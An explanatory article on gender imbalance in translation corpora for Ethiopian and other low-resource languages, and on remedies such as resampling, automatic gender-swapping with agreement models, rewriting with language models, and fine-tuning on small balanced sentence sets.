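Some of the Afan Oromo topics consisted of English words such as "download", "tattoo" and "video", so the researchers read about 300 randomly chosen sentences from that corpus. Only 53.8% were in Afan Oromo, while 40.3% were in other languages and 5.9% were mixed. A sample of this size has a margin of error of roughly six points. If the sample is representative, about 1.7 million of the 3.23 million pairs contain a sentence fully in Afan Oromo.

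The Amharic corpus, the largest of the three, had the most abusive content about women. The researchers ran the topic model on only the sentences containing masculine keywords such as "he" and "brother". One of the resulting Amharic topics, about social roles, had a derogatory term for female sex workers among its most typical words. Sentences with feminine keywords produced topics about reproduction and marriage, including one with the phrase "her virginity".

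Nigatu and colleagues show that a larger corpus is not necessarily a better one, but their evidence that abuse increases with size is weak. They rely on lists of typical words, which don't show what share of the sentences is abusive. With only three corpora in three languages, they also can't separate the effect of size from that of the source websites. Even MAFAND, which has fewer than 2,000 Amharic sentences, had a topic that combined "hot girls", "for rich people" and "monster".

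### How the data changed a model's predictions

The researchers also tested what a model learns from this text. They took AfriBERTa, a language model whose original training had included all three languages, and trained it further on the NLLB data. Then they gave it sentences with a missing word, based on 22 sentences about occupations, and compared the gender of its answer with the gender the context required. The results for gaps that needed a feminine word were:

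| | Feminine answers, before → after | Masculine answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 19.7% → 18.4% | 35.5% → 46.1% |
| Afan Oromo | 13.4% → 17.0% | 8.9% → 14.3% |
| Tigrinya | 26.2% → 55.4% | 44.6% → 10.8% |

(The remaining answers were neutral or made no sense.)

In Amharic and Afan Oromo, the extra training made masculine answers more common even where they were wrong. Some adjectives also strongly affected which gender the models chose. After the Amharic word for "big", the models always chose a masculine word, even when the adjective had its feminine ending.

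In Tigrinya, by contrast, masculine answers in feminine gaps fell by 33.85 percentage points, although the Tigrinya corpus also had mostly masculine verbs and male names. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 65 sentences, which would mean that masculine answers fell from 29 to 7, but the model's five best guesses for each gap showed the same change.

The paper doesn't explain the exception. Perhaps AfriBERTa learned enough Tigrinya grammar from the additional text to use the feminine endings elsewhere in the sentence. A second model, mBERT, had no Tigrinya in its original training. After training on the same corpus, it filled 38.5% of the feminine gaps with masculine answers and 10.8% with feminine ones. The effect of a skewed corpus therefore seems to depend partly on the model's original training.

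### Cutting and repeating sentences

Suppose 100 sentences each mention one person, a man in 80 and a woman in 20. Resampling can balance them in two ways.

The first is to keep all 20 feminine sentences and only 20 of the masculine ones, which discards 60 of the 100. If f is the feminine share and is less than half, the share discarded is

(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

This is simply the gap between the masculine and feminine shares. If sentences about people were as unevenly split as the verbs in the worst case of the audit, balancing them would discard 72 of every 100. (Sentences that mention nobody can stay.)

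Such losses matter less for English than for Tigrinya. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell et al., 2021) estimated the number of correct sentences in the web data for 21 languages and compared it with the BLEU scores of a multilingual translation system trained largely on such data. For translation from English, the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that correct sentences are valuable where there are few of them, though a correlation doesn't prove that removing sentences lowers quality. The discarded masculine sentences also contain words for objects, places and actions that may occur nowhere else in the corpus.

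The other way is to use every feminine sentence four times, giving 80 masculine and 80 feminine examples. This has the same effect as giving each feminine sentence four times the weight in the training objective. It keeps all the data, but there are still only 20 different sentences about women. If none of them contains the feminine form of "governed", repeating them won't add it.

Repetition also copies whatever else the sentences have in common. In the audit, Amharic sentences with feminine keywords were often about marriage and childbirth, and repeating them would strengthen those associations. Overall balance also doesn't ensure balance within each occupation. If 15 of the 20 women are nurses and none are engineers, four copies of each sentence produce 60 mentions of female nurses and still none of female engineers.

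Heavy repetition can lower a model's overall performance. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) had the same English texts translated into 115 languages for *SMOL*. When they trained a model to translate in both directions, each English target sentence appeared about 115 times per pass through the data. The model overfitted, memorising these sentences instead of learning to translate, and its performance fell for every language pair. Four copies are far fewer than 115, but many web corpora already contain accidental copies. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a project to build a cleaner Somali corpus, found that 17.3% of an existing "cleaned" Somali corpus consisted of exact duplicates.

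### The chance that a feminine form is missing

A small corpus may lack the feminine form of a word altogether. Let f be the share of a verb's uses that are feminine. Each use is then masculine with probability 1 − f, and the chance that n uses include no feminine form is

(1 − f)ⁿ

Spanish data gives a plausible range for f. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find the nouns and pronouns that refer to people in four Spanish datasets. Masculine ones outnumbered feminine ones by between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1, so f was between 1/5 = 0.20 and 1/7 ≈ 0.14. The count treats masculine plurals for mixed groups as masculine, so the share of women among the people mentioned may be higher than f. The third row below uses 8%, close to the lowest share of female names in the Ethiopian audit.

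| Feminine share of uses | No feminine form in 5 uses | In 10 uses | In 20 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 14% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

With a feminine share of 14%, a verb that occurs five times has almost an even chance of never appearing in the feminine. It would need 20 uses to have a 95% chance of appearing in that form at least once. A large Spanish corpus easily provides that many for common verbs, but many languages have much less text. *EthioMT* (Tonja, Kolesnikova and colleagues, 2024) gathered translation data for 23 Ethiopian languages. For 19 of them, the data was entirely religious, with between 7,000 and 29,000 sentences each. Sidama, which has about four million speakers, had 28,000.

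Rich morphology makes gaps more likely because it divides a verb's uses among many forms. If a quarter of a verb's uses are in the past tense and a fifth of those are feminine, the feminine past tense accounts for only 5% of all uses. The chance that it is missing from 20 uses is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An Amharic verb can also mark its object, such as the person being helped or seen, which makes each combination rarer still.

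The formula assumes that the uses are independent and that each has the same chance of being feminine. In real text, feminine forms cluster. An article about one woman may use five feminine verbs in a row, and the next article may use none. When f is 0.2, the formula gives a 33% chance that a verb used five times has no feminine form, but the chance rises to 80% in the extreme case where all five uses come from one article about one person.

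Verbs also differ in how often they are feminine. Suppose half are never feminine and the other half are feminine 40% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. With five uses each, about 54% of the verbs would never appear in the feminine. Both departures from the formula make missing forms more common than the table suggests.

Translation models work with fragments of words, so a model can sometimes produce a feminine form missing from the corpus by combining a known stem with a feminine ending that appears on other verbs. This is harder with irregular forms, and even when the feminine form is regular, the model can still produce a masculine form that is frequent in the corpus. Cutting masculine sentences or repeating feminine ones doesn't add the missing forms, so the corpus needs new sentences.

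### Why more web text doesn't solve the problem

Collecting more text from the same sources makes missing forms less likely but doesn't change the gender proportions, so if a source is 80% masculine, a larger sample of it will be too. For low-resource languages, much of the text that can be mined automatically from the web is unusable.

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to inspect 205 corpora from five large web collections, reading up to 100 lines of each. In 87 corpora, less than half of the text was usable, and 15 had no correct sentences. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora and some didn't know the languages, so these are rough figures for the worst part of the web data. The figures may also understate the problems, because the volunteers were told to overlook minor translation mistakes.

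Many sentence pairs were in the right languages but had different meanings. In one pair, the English named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and the Dutch named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In WikiMatrix, a collection mined from Wikipedia, an average of 68% of the pairs per language had this kind of error. Such an error could match an English sentence about a woman with a translation about a man. Nigatu and colleagues counted feminine forms only in the target language, so their counts wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

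Filtering makes a corpus cleaner but also discards usable text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language-identification program to one Afan Oromo corpus, the share of sentences in Afan Oromo rose from 2% to 33%. The filter also removed half of the Afan Oromo sentences and reduced the corpus from about 22,000 sentences to 1,000.

Language identification programs still make many errors on web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) tested eight of them on lines that volunteers had labelled in 109 languages. Average F1 scores, counting only the languages each program covers, ranged from 44 to 79. GlotLID, which recognises the most languages of the eight, scored 97 on clean Wikipedia text and 69 on web text, although the two tests cover different sets of languages. For many small languages, GlotLID's only training text is the Bible, and it tends to select religious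 pages when used to filter web text. A corpus collected this way can therefore reproduce the subject matter and mostly male names of the training text.

Newer collections are better in some respects. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), fluent speakers checked 23 languages and found few documents in the wrong language, except in the Bosnian corpus, which was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian one, which contained a lot of Spanish. Data for smaller languages is still poor. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) examined a sample of 50 mined sentence pairs and found an average quality of 2.94 out of 5 and 32% religious content, with the worst problems in Fongbe, a language of Benin.

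Machine translation has also produced much of the text in low-resource corpora. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. In the ten languages with the least data, a translated sentence had versions in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Translations that existed in eight or more languages were of clearly lower quality, which suggests they were machine-translated. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before current systems existed. Text from the older systems presumably has their masculine default too, so a new model trained on it would learn their gender errors.

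Existing datasets overlap, so combining them adds less data than their sizes suggest. Nigatu and colleagues found that the NLLB data already contained 39% of an Amharic corpus of 140,000 pairs and more than 70% of two Bible collections.

The underlying problem is a shortage of writing about women. An earlier study cited by Nigatu and colleagues found that over 63% of the nouns, pronouns and verbs in an Afan Oromo school textbook referred to males. There are few written records of Ethiopia's women leaders, of its communities' institutions that protect women's rights, or of their festivals that celebrate women, so a better web search can't make up for the shortage.

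### Collecting text for balance

The alternative is to pay people to write or translate sentences chosen for gender balance. Good translation alone won't balance a corpus, because the translations mention the same people as the source. FLORES contains sentences translated by hand from English Wikipedia, but fewer than 20% of its names in the three Ethiopian languages were female.

Because professional translation is expensive and the budget covered only one set of sentences, Caswell and colleagues looked for a small set of English sentences that included as many common words as possible. The final set had 863 sentences and 5,519 different words. A random sample needed about 58,000 sentences, 67 times as many, to cover the target vocabulary equally well. The selection still required human judgement, since the program tended to select strings such as "Sell hand mood situation connect proper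 decision today spread true."

The same approach could target missing feminine forms. Suppose the aim is to collect five feminine uses of each of 1,000 verbs. If 14% of verb uses in ordinary text are feminine, this takes on average 5 / 0.14 ≈ 36 uses per verb, or 36,000 in all, while sentences written for the purpose need to contain only 5,000.

But a list of English words wouldn't be enough, because an Amharic translator given "the judge arrived" has no reason to make the judge a woman. The collection would need a list of the target-language forms to cover, including verbs with attached pronouns, and instructions that specify the gender of everyone mentioned in a sentence, and of the speaker and listener where the grammar marks it. It would also need a running count for each occupation and verb, so that the organisers could correct an imbalance while they still had money. Some of the material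 should be written in the target language first, because translating from English can, as Caswell and colleagues acknowledge, produce unnatural text and miss subjects that matter to the speakers. Stories about Ethiopian women leaders are an example of such a subject.

The scarcest resource is people who can translate, check or label text. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a news corpus that native speakers translated, with others checking the translations and discussing problem sentences, and a coordinator managing the work for each language. Such teams are hard to assemble. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025) limited its evaluation to three languages because the researchers couldn't arrange human translators for more. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered authorship to anyone who labelled 100 documents, but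 many languages still had only one volunteer. Caswell and colleagues couldn't check the fluency of all their translations because some languages had no trusted native speakers outside the translation agency.

Automation removes only part of this work. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) uses AI agents to audit Slovak web text, but the rules they check still have to come from people who know the language.

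New data can still be collected on a fairly large scale. *AfriMMT-EA* (Etori, Ezema and colleagues, 2026) provides translation data for 54 languages from five East African countries. Including gender in the plan for such a project would cost much less than starting another project later to cover it.

Hand-made sentences can't equalize the number of sentences about men and women in a large mined corpus. If 80% of a million sentences about people are about men and the rest are about women, balancing them would take 600,000 new sentences about women. The SMOL collection has about 97,000 examples across all its languages. A few thousand well-chosen sentences can supply feminine forms and occupations that the corpus lacks, but the rest of the data would still be mostly masculine.

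## Generating gender-swapped sentences in languages with agreement

Paid writers can produce a few thousand sentences about women, but a program that correctly turned existing sentences about men into sentences about women could produce hundreds of thousands. Zmigrod and colleagues built an early program of this kind for languages with agreement. It works in four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence to find how its words relate to one another, along with each word's lemma and grammatical features.
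2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other words must change to agree with that noun.
4. Reinflect those words, which means producing their new forms from their lemmas.

Programs for analysis and inflection already existed, so only the inference in step 3 was new. The researchers had no paired masculine and feminine sentences to train on, so they used treebanks, which are sets of sentences that people have annotated with grammatical structure. The treebanks came from Universal Dependencies, an open project that covers more than 150 languages with a single annotation scheme.

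### How the program infers the changes

The inference uses a Markov random field, a model that scores every possible combination of tags in a sentence. A tag is a word's set of grammatical features, such as "masculine singular". The probability of a combination is proportional to a product of scores:

P(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the list of tags, T is the tree of grammatical links between the words, and p is the list of the words' parts of speech, such as noun or adjective. The product runs over all the links, each of which joins a word i to a word j and has a label ℓ, such as "subject".

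The agreement factor ψ scores how well the tags of two linked words fit. Training adjusts ψ to make the tags in the treebank as probable as possible. Because ψ depends on the link's label, the model can learn that a Hebrew verb agrees with its subject but not with its object. The model uses only the tags, parts of speech and links, not the words themselves.

The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes. The strength parameter α is always greater than 1, and if it were large enough, only the chosen noun would change. The researchers tried six values and chose log α = 1, or α ≈ 2.7.

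In *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto*, the links and genders are:

| Word | Links to | Gender before | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *el* (the) | *ingeniero* | masculine | feminine |
| *ingeniero* (engineer) | *experto* | masculine | feminine |
| *alemán* (German) | *ingeniero* | masculine | feminine |
| *es* (is) | *experto* | none | none |
| *muy* (very) | *experto* | none | none |
| *experto* (skilled) | top of the tree | masculine | feminine |

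The program starts by making *ingeniero* feminine. The article *el* then has two options:

- Staying masculine scores α × ψ(masculine, feminine).
- Becoming feminine scores 1 × ψ(feminine, feminine).

The article therefore changes if ψ(feminine, feminine) is more than α times as large as ψ(masculine, feminine). Suppose the learned ratio for articles and nouns is 50 to 1. Since 50 is above 2.7, *el* becomes feminine. The same comparison determines the gender of *alemán* and *experto*. If the treebank had few examples of some kind of link, the learned ratio might be only 2 to 1, and the word would wrongly stay masculine.

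The inflection model then predicts each new form from a lemma and a tag, which gives *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*. This step is fairly reliable, with 97.8% accuracy for Spanish and 95.2% for Hebrew.

The links also keep the second article in *El ingeniero cerró la puerta* ("The engineer closed the door") from changing. *La* is linked to *puerta*, which is connected to *ingeniero* only through the verb. Spanish verbs like *cerró* have no gender, so changing the engineer's gender doesn't affect *puerta* or its article.

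### Accuracy in Spanish and Hebrew

Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand to test the program. The sentences were long, averaging 37 words. The researchers compared the random field with a few hand-written agreement rules, such as "adjectives and articles agree with their noun" for Spanish. They measured precision, the share of the program's gender changes that were right, and recall, the share of the necessary changes that it made.

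| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, hand-written rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, random field | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, hand-written rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, random field | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

(These are the results for the simpler of two versions of the random field. A version with a neural network did about equally well.)

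The program rarely changed a word that should have stayed the same, but it missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. The tag accuracy in the last column makes the results look better than they are, because it includes words that didn't need to change. The published precision, recall and tag accuracy imply that only about a fifth of the words counted had to change, so a program that changed nothing would get about 80% of the tags right.

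A swapped sentence is correct only if every necessary change is made. If the program finds each one with probability r, and its errors are independent, it finds all k of them with probability rᵏ:

| Words that must change | All found, Spanish | All found, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 62% |
| 2 | 55% | 39% |
| 3 | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 22% | 9% |

*El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* has three words that must agree with the noun in gender, so about 60% of Spanish sentences like it would have at least one word in the wrong gender after the swap. Inflection errors would make the results slightly worse.

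The errors probably aren't independent, because one mistake in the analysis can affect several words. The share of Spanish sentences with three such words that are fully correct could range from 22%, if the errors were spread out as widely as possible, to 74%, if they all fell in the same sentences. Simple sentences are presumably correct more often than average, so a project could keep only short ones, but its data would be less varied.

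### Effects on stereotypes and grammar

The researchers also tested whether the swapped sentences reduced stereotyping in language models. They took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages and made gender-swapped copies of those containing a noun from that language's list of words for people. The lists were short, with 95 pairs for Hebrew and 259 for Spanish. About 20% of the sentences in those two languages contained a listed noun, compared with 10% in Italian and 7% in French. If a sentence contained several listed nouns, the program generated every combination of genders.

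For each language, they trained one model on the original text, one with copies from the random field, and one with copies from naive swapping, which ignores agreement. They measured stereotyping by comparing how likely a model was to begin a sentence with a masculine phrase and with its feminine equivalent:

log [ P(*El ingeniero bueno* …) / P(*La ingeniera buena* …) ]

Both phrases mean "The good engineer", and a result of zero means they are equally likely. The other adjectives were "bad", "smart" and "beautiful".

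The random field reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Naive swapping reduced it in only some languages. In the three languages other than Hebrew, the random field damaged grammar less than naive swapping did, and it sometimes made the model more grammatical than the original text did. The researchers link the Hebrew result to the program's lower accuracy in that language.

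The log-likelihoods for "The good engineer" show what naive swapping does to grammar. Values closer to zero mean a more probable phrase:

| Opening words | Original text | Naive swapping | Random field |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* (correct, a man) | −27.63 | −27.80 | −28.50 |
| *La ingeniera buena* (correct, a woman) | −31.34 | −31.65 | −30.46 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.22 | −27.06 | −33.49 |
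| *La ingeniero buena* (ungrammatical) | −33.22 | −32.80 | −33.56 |

After naive swapping, the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* became the most probable of the four phrases. If the reported values are natural logarithms, it was about twice as probable as the correct masculine phrase and about 100 times as probable as the correct feminine one. The model had learned the mistake from the copied sentences. With all four adjectives, it gave *El ingeniera* a higher probability than the correct *El ingeniero*.

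The stereotyping score for this phrase is the difference between the first two rows. It fell from 3.71 to 1.96 with the random field, so the masculine phrase went from about 41 times as probable as the feminine one to about 7 times. For naive swapping, the paper prints a score of 6.2, but its log-likelihoods give 31.65 − 27.80 = 3.85, which is only slightly worse than the original 3.71.

With "smart" and "beautiful", however, naive swapping reduced the gap about as much as the random field did. Grammar can therefore be badly damaged even when the stereotyping score is low, so researchers need to measure both.

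The test phrases also suit the random field because they consist of an adjacent article, noun and adjective, where agreement is easiest to infer. They wouldn't reveal damage to Hebrew verbs or to words later in the sentence.

### Sentences the program gets wrong

The program has particular trouble with nouns joined by "and". Because it has no coreference information, it may change *ingeniero* but leave *escritor* masculine in *Él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("He is an engineer and a writer").

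Adding coreference information would be difficult. The program can find the best combination of tags exactly and quickly because the grammatical links form a tree, with no loops. A coreference link between two words already connected through the tree would create a loop, and the exact method would no longer work. Approximate methods can handle loops, but they can return the wrong combination. The missing information also causes errors in Spanish when a noun modifies another noun or is an indirect object.

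Other errors come from choosing the wrong sentences to copy. Spanish *alemán* can mean a German man or the German language, and the program can't distinguish the two, so it could turn *El alemán es difícil* ("German is difficult") into *La alemana es difícil* ("The German woman is difficult"). A grammar check wouldn't catch this error because the copy is grammatical.

The program also starts only from nouns on its list, which leaves out much of ordinary conversation. For example, it would never select *Estoy confundido* ("I am confused", said by a man), because the only gendered word is an adjective that agrees with the speaker.

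### Which languages have the necessary tools

To run all four steps in a new language, a project needs:

- a treebank with lemmas and gender tags, to train the random field
- a parser, to find the grammatical links in new sentences
- a morphological analyser, to find each word's lemma and features
- an inflection model, to produce the new forms
- a list of words for people.

Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian had all of these in 2019. Their treebanks ranged from 5,241 training sentences for Hebrew to 14,554 for French. Treebanks for African languages are much rarer and usually smaller. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 15 of the 186 languages in a recent release of Universal Dependencies were African or African-based.

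**Hausa**, a West African language with masculine and feminine nouns, is in the best position of the four low-resource languages considered here. Buzaaba and colleagues annotated 1,158 Hausa news sentences, and Universal Dependencies has treebanks for four Hausa dialects. Parsers trained on part of the news treebank found the correct grammatical link for about 93% of words, which is encouraging for so little data. But the evaluation didn't cover gender tags, so it doesn't show how well a program could identify the gender of Hausa words.

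Amharic has more tools, but its Universal Dependencies treebank, *UD Amharic ATT*, is poorly suited to this method. The treebank has 1,074 sentences and tags gender on articles and pronoun-like endings but not on nouns or adjectives. It also splits subject-agreement endings from verbs and treats them as separate words.

The random field would not pass a change of gender through words that have no gender tag. In *nerswa eyemet'ach new* ("The nurse is coming", with a female nurse), *-wa* links to the noun, the noun links to the verb, and the verb links to its own ending. Neither the noun nor the verb stem has a gender tag, so changing *-wa* to the masculine *-u* would leave the verb feminine. Developers could avoid this by copying gender from the endings onto the noun and verb, but they would have to do so before training.

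The treebank is also of little use for training an inflection model, because its endings are split off. It has 656 verb lemmas and 655 verb forms, and 69 adjective lemmas and 69 adjective forms. A project would have to get inflected forms from another source, perhaps by running an analyser's rules in reverse.

The parser is a smaller obstacle. In the master's thesis *Breaking Barriers*, Jembere (2025) expanded the treebank and trained a complete set of Amharic tools on it, including a parser, lemmatiser and morphological analyser. The tools outperformed earlier Amharic parsers on several measures. Jembere paid particular attention to verb forms and agreement when expanding the treebank, so the new version may be a better starting point than the original.

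The **Tigrinya** treebank was still under development in August 2025, when *UD Annotation of Experience Clauses in Tigrinya* (Gasser and Amlesom Kifle, 2025) described part of the work, and was available by May 2026. Linguists constructed its sentences to illustrate the grammar. Such sentences cover rare constructions well, but a parser trained on them may do worse on ordinary text. HornMorpho can serve as the morphological analyser.

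Tigrinya grammar poses a further problem for the random field. Kifle and Gasser, in *Clefting and beyond in Tigrinya*, give the sentence *hisab iyya Aster zimiharet* ("It is math that Aster taught"). The word *iyya* ("is") is feminine because Aster is a woman, although it stands next to "math". Their annotation links *iyya* to "math" and "math" to the verb. If Aster were changed to a man, *iyya* should become the masculine *iyyu*. The verb could change, but "math" would keep its gender, so *iyya* would have no direct link to a word that had changed.

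Kifle and Gasser found 253 sentences with this kind of emphasis among the first 10,000 in a Tigrinya corpus. In some of them, the emphasised word refers to the person, and the link would lead to the right noun.

**Beja**, a Cushitic language spoken mainly in Sudan, Egypt and Eritrea, lacks a more basic resource, the lemma annotations from which reinflection starts. Universal Dependencies' *UD Beja Autogramm* has grammatical features and dependency links, but someone would have to add lemmas before the method could work.

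Compiling lists of words for people takes less specialised work. Zmigrod and colleagues extracted theirs from WordNet, a lexical database, and corrected them by hand. Speakers could write a similar list from scratch, since 95 pairs covered a fifth of the Hebrew sentences. For Amharic, the list would also need unpaired nouns like *hakim* ("doctor").

Even a treebank isn't necessarily expensive. Buzaaba and colleagues paid each annotator US$750 and had two annotators and a coordinator per language. Finding native speakers trained in grammatical annotation is harder. For translation, the project would also have to keep the other sentence in each pair consistent with the swap.

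### Rewriting with fewer tools

*Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (Jain, Popovic and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of these tools by restricting the task to short Spanish sentences. It starts with about 22.5 million subtitles of up to ten words each and uses a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, to help find sentences in which a gendered word has no noun to agree with.

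In *Creo que es correcta* ("I believe it is correct"), no other word determines the adjective's gender, so the rules add a version with *correcto*. In *La solución es correcta* ("The solution is correct"), the adjective has to agree with the feminine noun *solución*, so they leave the sentence unchanged.

The researchers then trained a translation model to turn each sentence into its gender-swapped version, using about 2.2 million pairs, including sentences that should stay the same. People who checked the development and test pairs corrected about 6% of the sentences, a much lower error rate than the compounding calculation gives for Zmigrod and colleagues' longer sentences.

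This method can change a speaker's gender, turning *Estoy confundido* into *Estoy confundida*, whereas the random field's noun list misses speakers. But it can't handle "I am happy and they are angry", where two adjectives describe different people. It also treats people and objects alike, so many of the added sentences, like the one with *correcto*, may be about things, and these don't increase the number of references to women in a corpus.

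The method also needs a lot of text, because only about one subtitle in 20 matched its rules. At that rate, the 1.39 million Tigrinya sentences that Nigatu and colleagues examined would yield fewer than 70,000 matches, and probably far fewer, because much of that corpus is religious text rather than conversation. The rules are specific to Spanish, so speakers of each new language would have to write their own.

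Researchers now call this kind of task gender rewriting, a term that also covers making sentences gender-neutral. *GeNRe* (2025) describes a French system that does this with collective nouns, and lists earlier rewriting systems for Arabic, German, Portuguese and English. Neutral sentences can reduce the number of masculine forms in a corpus, but they don't add the missing feminine ones.

### Swapped sentences written by language models

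A single instruction to a large language model, such as "Rewrite this sentence so that the engineer is a woman," could in principle replace all four steps. This would require no separate parser, analyser or inflection model, and the model could use the meaning of the sentence to tell whether a word refers to a German man or the German language.

Some recent systems give the model a much smaller role. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), the program supplies a list of candidate words and the language model chooses the one that fits best. For "The young researcher presented innovative findings", the prompt lists "senior" as a better choice than candidates such as "elderly" and "geezer". This improves on a fixed list of pairs, but someone still has to write the candidates. The model also replaces only one word, so in Spanish it could choose *ingeniera* correctly and still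 leave *el* and *experto* masculine.

Generating gender-swapped sentences in English still does not require a language model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a fixed word list, as Lu and colleagues did in 2018, and leaves quotations, code and web addresses unchanged.

Asking a language model to do only the grammatical analysis doesn't remove the need for a treebank either. Buzaaba and colleagues gave several models sentences in nine African languages and compared them with Stanza, a conventional parser trained on the new treebanks:

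| | Correct links | Correct links and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five examples | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no examples | 65.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2, five examples | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 40.4% | 16.5% |

The language models improved greatly when given five annotated examples from the treebanks. Newer models may do better. A model can also write a correct sentence without being able to label its structure, as most people can, so these scores don't directly measure how well a model would swap gender.

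A more direct concern is that models default to masculine forms. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) found that models consistently used masculine generics (masculine nouns for people of any gender) in response to ordinary instructions, whether or not the prompt contained such nouns. An explicit request for a feminine sentence should help with the person it names, but the model might still use masculine forms for other people in the sentence or add them when it rephrases something.

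Somebody has to check the sentences a language model has gender-swapped, and an automatic check can miss the most likely errors. With the English word-list method, swapping a sentence twice restores the original. A project could ask a language model to swap each sentence twice and reject any that came back different. This would catch lost words and unwanted rephrasing. But suppose the model changes *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very expert") to *La ingeniera alemana es muy experto*, leaving the last adjective masculine. Swapping back restores the original, so the faulty sentence passes.

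Catching that error requires a reliable parser and analyser, or a person who knows the language. A language model can write the sentences without these tools, but a project still needs them, or enough speakers, to check how many are correct.

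## Fine-tuning translation systems on small balanced sets

A speaker can check a few hundred short sentences by hand, so a project that needs only that many can do without a parser, a treebank or an inflection model. Saunders and Byrne (2020) provide the best evidence that so few can be enough. They fine-tuned an English–German system on 388 sentences, and its WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.3%. Training took minutes on a single graphics processor.

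Saunders and Byrne (2020) treated gender bias as a problem of domain adaptation, which means training an existing system further on one kind of text, such as medical reports, so that it translates that kind better. Their "domain" was text in which women and men do every job equally often. They expected a small, trusted set to work better than a large one that a program had balanced imperfectly, and compared the two in German, Spanish and Hebrew.

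### Template sentences and machine-swapped data

Each of the 388 sentences followed the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work." The researchers translated the masculine and feminine templates by hand, used a translation system to draft the names of the professions, and checked the results. A Spanish pair might read:

- *El ingeniero terminó su trabajo.* (a man)
- *La ingeniera terminó su trabajo.* (a woman)

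A Hebrew pair would also differ in the verb, but the verb is always "finished", so the set covers very little of Hebrew's gender agreement. Every sentence has one person and one pronoun, so no example requires the model to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, which is what WinoMT tests.

The model could also raise its score just by learning the names of professions it had rarely seen. To check this, the researchers made a second set by removing every sentence with a profession that occurs in WinoMT. This left 216 sentences, so they added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388.

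The larger sets came from the original training data. A script swapped English words such as "he" and "she", and the original translation system then translated the swapped sentences. This avoided changing the gender of German, Spanish or Hebrew sentences directly. The researchers added the new sentence pairs to the original ones to make a balanced set.

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
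| Sentence pairs in the training data | 17.6 million | 10 million | 185,000 |
| Pairs with a gendered English word | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 21,400 |
| Masculine sentences per feminine one | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The Spanish data, from the United Nations, looks almost balanced, but many of its feminine sentences contain phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which don't show women in any occupation. The system trained on it produced 6.3 masculine translations for every feminine one on WinoMT, the most lopsided ratio of the three.

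### Weaker results in Hebrew

| WinoMT accuracy | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the machine-swapped balanced set | 64.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 388 sentences without WinoMT's professions | 71.2% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 profession sentences | 78.3% | 68.6% | 65.7% |

The profession sentences helped in every language, by 18.2 points in German, 19.0 in Spanish and 14.4 in Hebrew. The machine-swapped data took hours to train on, helped much less in German and Spanish, and made the Hebrew system worse.

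The gain in Hebrew also depended more on having WinoMT's professions in the training set. Without them, the gain was 11.1 points in German (61% of the full gain), 14.5 in Spanish (76%) and 5.2 in Hebrew (36%).

Saunders and Byrne conclude that the fine-tuned model doesn't simply memorise vocabulary. This is convincing for German and Spanish, but most of the Hebrew model's improvement seems to have come from seeing WinoMT's profession words during fine-tuning. This is probably because many feminine job titles are rare or missing in the 21,400 gendered sentences, so the system had to learn these forms during fine-tuning. The set without WinoMT's professions also covered fewer professions overall, which could account for part of the loss, but that was equally true in all three languages.

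If this explanation is right, a project for a language with little data can't rely on a few examples to teach the system a general rule. Its fine-tuning set should include the feminine form of every profession the system needs to translate.

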